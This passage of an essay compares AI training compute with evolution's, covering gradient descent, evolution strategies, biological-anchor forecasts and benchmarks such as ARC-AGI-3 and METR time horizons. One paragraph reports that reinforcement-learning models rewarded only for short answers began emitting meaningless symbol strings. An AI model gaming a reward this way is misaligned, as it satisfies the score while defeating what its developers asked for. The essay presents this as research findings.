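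Living cells are a harder case for the optimist. They show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, and chip makers can now carve patterns billionths of a metre across, but nobody has built a comparable self-copying machine from non-living parts. More precise tools haven't made up for the missing design the way more powerful engines can make up for a poor wing.

Computing power may be more useful than precision, because developers can use it to search for designs as well as to run them. With 1,000 times the computation needed to train one brain-sized network, they could train 1,000 different ones and keep the best. They could not search on evolution's scale this way, since a billion candidates would take a billion times the computation. So the comparison with flight holds only if fairly few well-chosen trials are enough, as they were for the Wrights.

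### The rest of the bird

Aircraft transformed travel and war without doing everything birds can. An airliner can't find its own food, heal a torn wing or land on a branch. A 2022 parody of AI sceptics makes the same point by arguing that most birds' jobs are safe because no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can.

The comparison with flight is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI won't matter until it can do everything people do, but it is less helpful to someone predicting general intelligence. If a "general flying machine" must do everything a bird does, engineers have failed to build one for more than a century.

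The Wrights could ignore most of what birds do because their goal was narrow and easy to measure. They needed enough lift to carry the weight, enough thrust to overcome the drag, and a way for the pilot to control the plane. Developers who want AI to cope with unfamiliar tasks and rare situations can't leave out generality and robustness, because those are what they are trying to build.

Aircraft did eventually become robust. The longest flight of 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and soon afterwards a gust of wind wrecked the machine on the ground. In 1906 the Wrights rebuilt an engine after about 12 hours of running. Hobbs writes that the Liberty, an American engine from the First World War, couldn't run for 100 hours between overhauls until well after 1920. Decades of testing and accident investigations have made airliners extremely safe, without anything like a repeat of evolution.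 Airliners also depend on runways, weather forecasts and maintenance crews, much as driverless cars depend on detailed maps and remote staff.

Aviation has made much less progress toward generality. A kestrel can hover, glide, dive and land on a fence post. Engineers have mostly built separate machines for such tasks, including helicopters for hovering and sailplanes for soaring, and none of these machines can learn another's task.

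## Which shortcuts do AI developers have, and how much does each save?

The Wright brothers could skip most of evolution's search because they could test a wing without growing a bird. AI developers have more shortcuts than the Wrights did. They use calculus to adjust networks, write the learning program themselves, train it on human writing and choose what to reward. Some of these shortcuts produce skill without much robustness or generality, and only a few of the savings have been measured.

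### A billion directions from one calculation

Suppose a developer wants to slightly reduce the error of a neural network with a billion parameters. She could raise one parameter a little, run the network to see whether the error falls, then reset the parameter and try the next one. Testing every parameter this way would take a billion forward passes for one small improvement.

Gradient descent gets the same information for about the cost of three forward passes. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and calculus shows how much the result of each step changes when its input changes. The program starts from the error and works backwards through the chain, multiplying these rates together and reusing the results that many parameters share. It ends with the gradient, which has one number for every parameter. The saving is

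10^9 ÷ 3 ≈ 3 × 10^8

Natural selection has no backward pass. An animal leaves some number of offspring, and that number doesn't show which of its genes helped.

Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms dating from the 1960s, use scores in a similar way. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the program makes N copies of a network and adds a small random change to every parameter in each copy. It scores the copies, then moves the original towards those that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

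Most of that movement is noise. In their simplest model, the useful part of the update has the same size however many copies there are, while the noise is larger by a factor of

√((d − 1)/N)

where d is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and 30 copies, the noise is about 5,800 times as large as the useful part. Making the two equal would take about a billion copies, no better than testing the parameters one at a time. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) also finds that the sampling variance grows with the number of parameters in each of the network's matrices.

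On this calculation, gradient descent saves more than eight orders of magnitude per update for a billion-parameter network, and more for a larger one.

### Why can thirty copies be enough?

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) weakens that calculation. The researchers used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models, or train them further for a particular task. They needed a population of only 30 copies for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million parameters at most.

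The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. Two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, raised it by 17.9 and 21.4 points. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 percent, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5 percent.

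The simple calculation is right about the noise, but the models tolerate it better than the calculation predicts. Dailey and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one. They also report that Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the models' total drift was within a few percent of a random walk's.

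A formula from Dailey and colleagues shows why they can. The expected improvement from an update is roughly

(gain along the gradient) − α² × tr(Q) ÷ 2N

Here α is the step size, and tr(Q) adds up how sharply the score curves downwards in every direction. The sum can be small even with 7 billion directions if nearly all of them are flat. Once N is large enough to make the penalty negligible, adding more copies hardly helps. When the researchers trained a model on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per update levelled off at about 30 copies.

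Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that developers can fine-tune a pretrained model effectively while searching far fewer dimensions than it has parameters. If only 1,000 directions affected the score, then with 30 copies the noise in those directions would be about six times as large as the useful part, instead of thousands of times as large.

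In the Sudoku experiment, nearly every altered copy did worse than the original for much of the training, yet the original kept improving. Random changes in such a large space are almost exactly equal in length, so the downward curve lowers all the copies' scores by a similar amount. The remaining differences between the scores show which directions are better. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model a small step toward only the best of the 30 copies, it improved less than when they averaged all 30. A natural population without sex couldn't improve this way, because it can't average the changes in its unsuccessful members.

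### The search that came before

These results don't show that selection is nearly as efficient as gradient descent. The reinforcement learning methods that lost to evolution strategies use gradients, but in Countdown they, like evolution strategies, learn only from whether the final answer is right. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict text and gets feedback on every word.

The models had also been through that pretraining. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested how much this matters by adding random changes to pretrained models and counting how many versions improved. The share that improved was higher for larger models. They then tried almost pure guessing. They made 5,000 random versions, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat the standard methods, including evolution strategies, although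 running 50 models takes more compute per answer. Some of the improvement was in the format of the answers, not the reasoning.

Small changes to an untrained network almost never give a good solution. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. Without pretraining, none of a thousand random changes had much effect on its predictions. Pretraining on several kinds of curve did most of the search, so some random changes then gave good predictions for a straight line.

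Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, the random changes to a pretrained model that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others, more so in larger models. Random search near a pretrained model is therefore a way to get a skill with little computation, but not to get generality with little computation.

A fairer comparison starts both methods from nothing. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model from scratch with populations of 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population took around 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) as a baseline trained by gradient descent, and scored slightly better, at 3.40 bits per byte of text compared with 3.58 (lower is better). A population of 2 did much worse.

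That factor of 180 is the closest thing here to a direct measurement, but the comparison wasn't like for like. The evolved model used 8-bit whole numbers and a different design from the baseline, and its copies shared much of their arithmetic. Both models also predicted text poorly. The factor could be far larger for a billion-parameter model, though 3 × 10^8 is probably too high, because that calculation assumes all the noise matters.

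### Does a better search bring robustness?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies may make models more resistant to adversarial attacks, because the method favours networks that still work after random changes to their parameters. They cite earlier work for this but didn't test it. Adversarial attacks change a model's input, not its parameters, so a network that tolerates parameter changes won't necessarily resist them. Researchers also disagree about whether the method preserves a model's other abilities. Qiu and colleagues found that their models stayed closer to their original behaviour than models trained with reinforcement learning, but another 2026 paper is titled *Evolutionary strategies lead to catastrophic forgetting in llms*.

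Gradient descent may have a weakness that selection lacks. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that gradient descent doesn't have to fit what it learns into a genome, so it can store a huge number of separate patterns. The book's "wild guess" is that the language models of 2024 were mostly large collections of fairly shallow patterns. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, has 126 layers and performs at most about 500 steps in sequence for each piece of text it produces. Models that reason at length before answering can perform many more, and the book already describes the models of 2025 as less shallow. If the guess is right, a method without the genomic bottleneck has to get generality some other way.

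### Who writes the learning algorithm?

Most of evolution's computation went into finding a brain that learns well. Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that researchers will do this part themselves, by designing, writing, testing and revising a learning algorithm like the brain's, as they have with earlier learning algorithms. A program might still tune a few settings, such as the number of layers, but it wouldn't have to discover how learning works.

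His main reason is that automated search works much better when the thing to find is complicated and quick to run. A program that recognises trucks has to cope with countless shapes, colours and angles, which nobody could write down by hand, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms suit automated search poorly because one trial may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and because their principles are simple, for example that things are often made of other things, or that something seen once will probably appear again.

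If Byrnes is right, engineers would need about as much computation as Erdil estimates for one lifetime of learning, which is sixteen to eighteen orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total. The researchers' own thinking also takes computation, but the amount is small compared with Cotra's total. A hundred thousand researchers thinking around the clock for thirty years, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would perform about 10^29 FLOP.

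This assumes that developers find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could be simple even though nobody has written one yet. GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015, he says, because nobody had invented the transformer, and better algorithms than the transformer may also be undiscovered. He suggests that evolution took so long because a good learning algorithm wasn't enough. For early humans, sharing ideas and listening to them were each of little use without the other, whereas programmers can give a machine a whole culture at once.

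Hannun (2021), by contrast, argues in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that researchers should spend more computation on automated search. He thinks intelligence is too complex to design by hand, and that researchers leave better designs unexplored because they follow fashions. He also notes that evolution ran for about a billion times as long as a child takes to become intelligent, which he thinks supports more search even allowing for evolution's inefficiency.

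Hannun proposes repeating only part of evolution. He compares several starting points, from a simulated world in which self-copying has to arise by itself to ordinary machine learning in which people fix the design. Starting later takes less computation but requires more assumptions. He favours starting with something like the first large multicellular organisms and letting the rules of mutation and growth evolve too. He bases this choice partly on a graph of organisms' complexity at each stage of evolution, which he drew from his own judgement.

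The evidence up to 2021 favoured Byrnes's view. Hannun concedes that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and that human design usually did better. People also designed the transformer. But Hannun has a point about understanding, since researchers often can't explain why one design beats another.

GPT-3 complicates the division between the two views. People wrote its training program, but the trained model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without further changes to its parameters. Gradient descent therefore found a kind of learning procedure that nobody had written. Byrnes acknowledges this in an update to his essay, but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence. He thinks a general system must keep changing what it knows while it works on a problem, as people do.

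### How fast do designs improve?

Researchers have tried to measure how much computation better designs save once a basic approach exists, by estimating how much less a newer method needs to match an older result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of nearly three each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

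Estimates from late 2025 vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December by Ho, Denain and colleagues, combined many benchmarks into one scale and found a rate somewhat higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the computation needed to match an earlier model's abilities might fall by a factor of as much as 60 a year.

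The difference between the two rates compounds. Ten years at 3 times a year would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 60,000, while ten years at 60 times a year would reduce it by about 6 × 10^17, more than the gap between Cotra's total and the upper end of Erdil's lifetime range. This evidence doesn't justify extending either rate that far. A newer model may also catch up with less computation because its developers trained it on the output of a larger model, in which case part of the computation was done in training the larger model.

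Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the saving depends on scale. Much of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of training computation, so developers with small budgets gained much less than the average. All these figures measure skill on standard tests, so a method that reaches the same score with a tenth of the computation could be more or less robust than the old one.

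### What does human writing carry?

A language model's training data comes from people whose brains evolved and who then spent years learning. When a model learns to predict a proof or a repair manual, it gets the results of that evolution and education without repeating either.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He meant that it is the practical way to give a system a starting point for learning other things. He thinks the result is nothing like an animal, because the system begins by imitating documents. A zebra runs soon after birth using circuits that evolution built, which aren't found in any document.

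Nobody knows how much computation the data saves, but its origins give a sense of scale. Suppose a billion people wrote the text, and each person's brain performed 10^24 FLOP as they grew up. That totals 10^33 FLOP, about forty million times the computation used to train GPT-4. The saving is less than this, because a model doesn't recover everything people learned from what they write, and much of what they learned has no bearing on its work. Still, the estimate shows that a small training run can draw on a much larger amount of earlier computation.

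The success of language models therefore doesn't show that intelligence could arise from scratch, as it did in evolution, with so little computation. A developer may not care, since borrowing the results of earlier computation is as useful to her as not needing that computation. But she can borrow only what people recorded. They write down finished proofs far more often than failed attempts, and hardly anyone describes how to keep their balance on a wet floor.

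Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a deeper objection in his 2025 interview with Patel. He said that language models learn to mimic people and have no real goal, so they can't tell whether what they did was right, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those built on human text, and he doubts that imitation is a good place to start.

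The fine-tuning experiments are evidence against the last part of this. Some of the models that Qiu and colleagues used could solve almost no Countdown problems at first, but because they had been pretrained on human text, they improved quickly by trial and error. The untrained networks in Gan and Isola's experiment didn't have that advantage. Sutton could still be right about what happens later, if a system has to keep learning from experience for as long as it is in use.

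### Do evolved priors explain how quickly people learn?

People need far less data than language models do. A fifteen-year-old has heard perhaps 150 million words, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as many. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with Patel that a teenager knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make some of the model's mistakes.

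One explanation is that evolution gave children priors, built-in expectations about objects, people and perhaps grammar, which would make it unfair to compare them with an untrained network. If so, models may need some of their data to make up for skipping evolution.

Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight, hearing and movement, which are very old. He finds it much less convincing for language, mathematics and programming, which people learn quickly even though these skills are too recent for evolution to have had much effect. He takes this quick learning as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning.

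The size of the genome supports him. Humans and chimpanzees differ in roughly 1 percent of their genomes, or about 8 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have to be compressed by a factor of about 22,000 to fit that much knowledge of language into 8 megabytes. Zador and his colleagues compressed their networks by a factor of at most 361, and the head start this gave disappeared with further training.

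That is a good argument against a large inherited store of knowledge about language. It is weaker against priors in general, since children may learn what words mean by using knowledge of objects and other minds that evolved much earlier. Eight megabytes is also plenty of room for a better learning rule, so the question is still whether people can find such a rule themselves, as Byrnes expects.

### Choosing what to reward

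Natural selection tests each brain over a whole lifetime. A developer can instead give an AI a one-minute task and score it immediately, which uses about 16 million times less computation per score than thirty years of life.

A one-minute test can miss failures that take months to appear, as when a business runs well until its main supplier closes. Natural selection did act on whether animals survived winters and droughts. Short tests may therefore save some computation only by producing less robust systems.

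Simple rewards can also go wrong. Qiu and colleagues trained models to give short answers, such as "Red" when asked to name a primary colour. The reward only compared the length of each answer with that of the shortest correct one, and some models trained by reinforcement learning began to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do it even without the penalty, though one experiment can't show that they never would.

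Self-play and simulation also make experience easier to get. A program can play millions of games against itself without physical wear, but it may keep the blind spots it shares with its opponents, as the Go programs did.

The range of situations is harder to produce with little computation. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, summarise a talk by Ken Stanley, then at OpenAI, about an experiment in which mazes evolved along with programs that solved them. A maze could reproduce if at least one program solved it, and a program could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. Stanley also limited how many programs could reproduce by solving the same maze, so they couldn't all rely on the easiest one. The mazes became harder and more varied, but the experiment produced no other kind of problem. Stanley considered the lack of richness in simulated environments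 a major limit on the whole approach.

His rule that a solution need only be good enough points to a risk in choosing an objective. Rewarding only the best solution can make a search settle too early on one kind of answer. Nature lets many mediocre designs survive, and some of them later lead to better ones.

A talk by the biologist Steve Frank, in the same report by Millhouse and colleagues, suggests that robustness needn't come from the search. A company can store data safely on cheap, unreliable disks if a controller keeps copies on several of them. Similarly, warm-blooded animals can manage with proteins that work only in a narrow temperature range, because the body holds its temperature steady. In both cases, the whole system becomes more robust while its parts become less so. Frank called his extension of the idea to neural networks speculative, but engineers already put fallible models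 inside systems that check their work. This may take far less computation than making the model itself reliable. The system then depends on the checks, and Frank warned that this kind of dependence is hard to reverse.

### Mutations that a language model proposes

Decades of attempts to evolve computer programs produced little. Yampolskiy found that most apparent successes before 2018 improved a solution whose form people had already chosen. One review he quotes found no evolved program with more than two nested loops (instructions to repeat something). He also noted that nobody was running such a search indefinitely, though you would expect people to do so if the results kept improving. One project did produce two patentable inventions, but a run took 28.8 days on a thousand-node machine.

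Suppose an improvement to a program needs 40 particular characters, and no partial version works. With 95 possible characters in each place, there are about 10^79 combinations. A language model trained on a lot of code might produce the right change once in a few thousand attempts.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses this idea. It gives language models a program along with earlier attempts and their scores, and the models propose edits. A separate program runs and scores each new version. The system keeps a varied set of good versions to build on in the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had stood since 1969. Google also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovered 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources.

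ShinkaEvolve, a successor from the company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer attempts. The company reported in 2025 that ShinkaEvolve had improved on the best known solution to a problem of packing circles into a square after testing only 150 programs.

These systems succeed where blind digital evolution stalled, but they don't show how much computation blind evolution would have needed, because nobody has run it until it reached the same results. Like the Core War search, they start with models that have learned from human code, and they need an automatic test. If the test checks only speed, the search can select a faster program that fails in a rare case the test leaves out.

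### What is each shortcut worth?

These savings overlap, because a developer who writes the learning algorithm no longer needs a faster way to evolve it. Multiplying them together would therefore overstate the total. The factors of 10^17 for human design, 3 × 10^8 for gradient descent and 10^7 for short tests would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to a few hundred million, which a phone can perform in less than a second.

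| Shortcut | Saving in computation | Status | Robustness or generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, tiny language model from scratch | About 180 times, in GPU-hours | Measured, with different designs | Not tested |
| Gradient descent, one update of a billion parameters | Up to 3 × 10^8 times | Estimated, probably too high | May favour many shallow patterns |
| People write the learning algorithm | 10^16 to 10^18 times, if it matches the brain's | Estimated | Depends on the algorithm |
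| Later improvements in design | About 3 to 60 times a year | Estimated | Tests mostly measure skill |
| Human-made data | No reliable figure | Unknown | Broad, but limited to what people recorded |
| One-minute tests instead of thirty-year lives | About 10^7 times per score | Estimated | Misses slow failures |
| Simulation and self-play | No general figure | Unknown | Often confined to the simulated world |
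| Mutations proposed by a language model | No general figure | Unknown | Only what the automatic test rewards |

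## How have the forecasts fared, and how general and reliable are today's systems?

Cotra's 2020 forecast seems to have predicted AI about twenty years too late. A forecast that relied on evolution's computation should err in that direction if the shortcuts save as much as they seem to, but the evolution anchor contributed very little to this error.

### How much did the evolution anchor matter?

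Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Besides evolution's total, she considered five other amounts of computation that might be enough. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Three neural network anchors, which got most of the weight, start from a network that performs about 10^16 FLOP for every second's worth of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain. Training it takes

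training FLOP = 10^16 × H × n

Here H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. The network has to train on n stretches of that length, and n grows with the number of parameters. H may be about a second for a program that predicts the next word, but it could be years for skills that take that long to pay off. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split the range into short, medium and long. Her genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

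| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 20% | 24% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 35% |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 15% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 3% |

Each set of weights adds up to 90 percent, which leaves 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The weights for Cotra come from Hobbhahn's comparison, but Epoch AI gives 15 percent for the short horizon and 20 percent for the long one. According to Epoch AI, Cotra estimated about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, reaching 50 percent in 2052. When she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

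The evolution anchor is the most demanding of the six, so nearly all of its 10 percent weight falls after Cotra's median of 2052. If she had dropped it and spread that weight proportionally over the rest of her forecast, the new median would be the date by which her original forecast gave 45 percent, or roughly 2049. Including evolution therefore delayed the median by only about three years. Her model also assumed that better algorithms would halve the anchor's requirement of 10^41 FLOP every two years until it levelled off at 10^36.

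In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn cut evolution's weight to 3 percent. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he did this because he considered evolutionary algorithms inefficient. His best-guess median was 2036, sixteen years before Cotra's, but the lower weight on evolution explains only about two of those years. He also assumed that algorithms would improve roughly twice as fast as Cotra expected, and that a model would need about a third as much computation per second as a brain, rather than her ten times as much. He has since moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

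Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote a summary of the report for general readers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called the evolution analysis very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection.

### Yudkowsky's case against anchors

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless. He thinks comparing their computation is just as useless, and looks more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

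On his account, the date of AI's arrival depends on the computing power available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but not the other two. In 1988, for example, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive when he expected.

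Yudkowsky also thinks that estimates based on evolution are predictably too high. Researchers would need to re-evolve the brain only if they had no idea how to design one, and their knowledge grows, so they were always likely to find a method that takes less computation. He says he dismissed a figure of about 10^43 operations for this reason around 2006, without knowing that gradient descent would turn out to be the better method.

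This is a good argument against putting evolution's total near the middle of a forecast, but not against using that total as an upper limit, which is supposed to be too high. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how people will develop AI. Epoch AI similarly describes the compute needed to train a single huge model as a "soft upper bound". But the biological anchors report also gave a median, which can't be calculated from an upper limit alone.

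Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo later discussed how much freedom the method leaves the forecaster. Kokotajlo recalled changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably choosing numbers to fit an intuition they already have. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be right, because people can use a spreadsheet to learn what their assumptions imply even if it can't help them choose those assumptions.

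### Why did the forecast come out too late?

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to the forecast growth rate of effective compute, which is the computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because each year physical computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Over five years, the actual rate produces a 140,000-fold increase, compared with 600-fold at the forecast rate.

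In this account, 3.6 is both the total growth the forecasters expected and the actual growth in physical computation, which could be a coincidence. Alexander says the forecasters expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, which implies that they expected physical computation to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If so, physical computation grew 1.3 times as fast as they expected and algorithmic efficiency 2.3 times as fast.

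Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved about every 16 months. She assumed progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could improve directly on a narrow test but not on a system nobody had yet built. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier than on older, easier ones.

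Davidson's version included AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. The corrected model's date matches what many forecasters now expect, but that doesn't show it is right. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, and not only because of algorithmic progress. One reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that her update gave about five reasons, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

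Faster growth also makes the evolution anchor look much closer. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, eighteen orders of magnitude less than the anchor. Effective compute would take 32 years to grow that much if it multiplied by 3.6 each year, but only 17 or 18 years if it multiplied by 10.7. Both trends are unlikely to last that long, since a training run would then need about five billion times the physical computation of GPT-3's. Researchers measured the efficiency gains on today's kinds of model, so nobody knows whether those gains would make it any easier to re-run evolution.

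Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. This is probably a slip, because although Erdil's estimate from sunlight is also 10^45, Alexander describes his number as the computation in animals' brains. The discrepancy doesn't affect his conclusion, because the 2030 date comes from Crox's calculation. Alexander also says the forecast hardly changes if you keep only the anchor he finds most plausible, a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days.

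Some forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, predicts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project's forecast dates have since moved slightly earlier. The project's original model set the effective compute required using measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete. Ahuja and Schmidt argued in 2023 that biological anchors were becoming less important because forecasters could extrapolate from real systems.

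### How far below evolution's total are today's systems?

The largest published estimate of training compute is Epoch's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 model. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reported this figure in September 2025. It is about 200 times the training compute of PaLM and 50 to 5,000 times Erdil's estimate of the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years. It is more than fourteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor, and more than eleven below the 10^38 FLOP needed under the lower-limit reading with a thousandfold discount.

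The leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have no published estimates of training compute. If training runs kept growing 3.6 times a year, the largest would have reached roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026. Even a run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would be twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

Evolution's total computation includes every design that failed, so a single training run isn't quite the right comparison. The reviewer Roodman, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, suggested modelling two levels of training, one where a single network or animal learns and one where researchers or natural selection search for better designs. If all the experiments that developers have ever run took 10,000 times as much computation as training Grok 4, the total would be 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Adding 10^29 for the thinking of a hundred thousand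 researchers hardly changes that total, which is still more than ten orders of magnitude below the anchor.

We can now begin to test Cotra's least demanding anchor, the lifetime anchor, against these numbers. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor. No AI system has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but Hobbhahn allows up to four years between having enough computation and such an effect, so the evidence against the lifetime anchor isn't conclusive. The short-horizon anchor is about three orders of magnitude further off and remains untested.

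### Games without instructions

Today's systems were built with so little computation that they would refute the lower-limit reading if they were robust and generally intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests whether they are. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. By July the best score was 30 percent.

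On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026). A harness is the software that gives a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play remains available to it. The standard harness is the fairer basis for comparison because it isn't tailored to any company's models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it at any moment.

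A player learns the rules of these games by trying things, and may have to rediscover a rule if the record of what happened drops out of context. The 37-point rise in score probably came from better handling of that record, since both results are for the same model on the same day.

The higher score is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules when the software around it keeps track of what the model has learned. People use notes for the same purpose, so it's fair to count the result. But the lower score shows how much the ability depends on that software. The games are also small and self-contained, and developers had six months to learn what kind of game to expect, even if the games used for scoring were new to the model. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while the Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

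### Half the time, or four times in five?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon. This is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons doubled roughly every 3.5 months during 2025 ("SWE" means software engineering).

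Completing a task half the time is not much use if failures are costly, so METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50 percent horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/T)

If the model succeeds 50 percent of the time on 16-hour tasks, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, 99 percent on tasks of 14 minutes, and 99.9 percent on tasks of less than a minute and a half.

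A real model can be less reliable than this rule predicts. In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at only 27 minutes, compared with the roughly 93 minutes the rule would give. A lower 80 percent horizon could mean that a model is erratic and occasionally fails any short task, or that it lacks a particular skill and fails the same fifth of short tasks every time. Trying again and checking the answer would help with occasional mistakes but not with a missing skill.

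Cotra's horizon length, H, measures how much experience it takes to judge a change during training, while METR's horizon measures how long a task the finished model can do. Alexander treats Cotra's short-horizon anchor as refuted because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but that is evidence about task length, not H. Karnofsky explains that a model trained only to write the next sentence well might produce a long essay by repeating that step. If training with a short horizon produces models that can work for hours, Cotra's short-horizon anchor becomes more plausible.

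### Research and business

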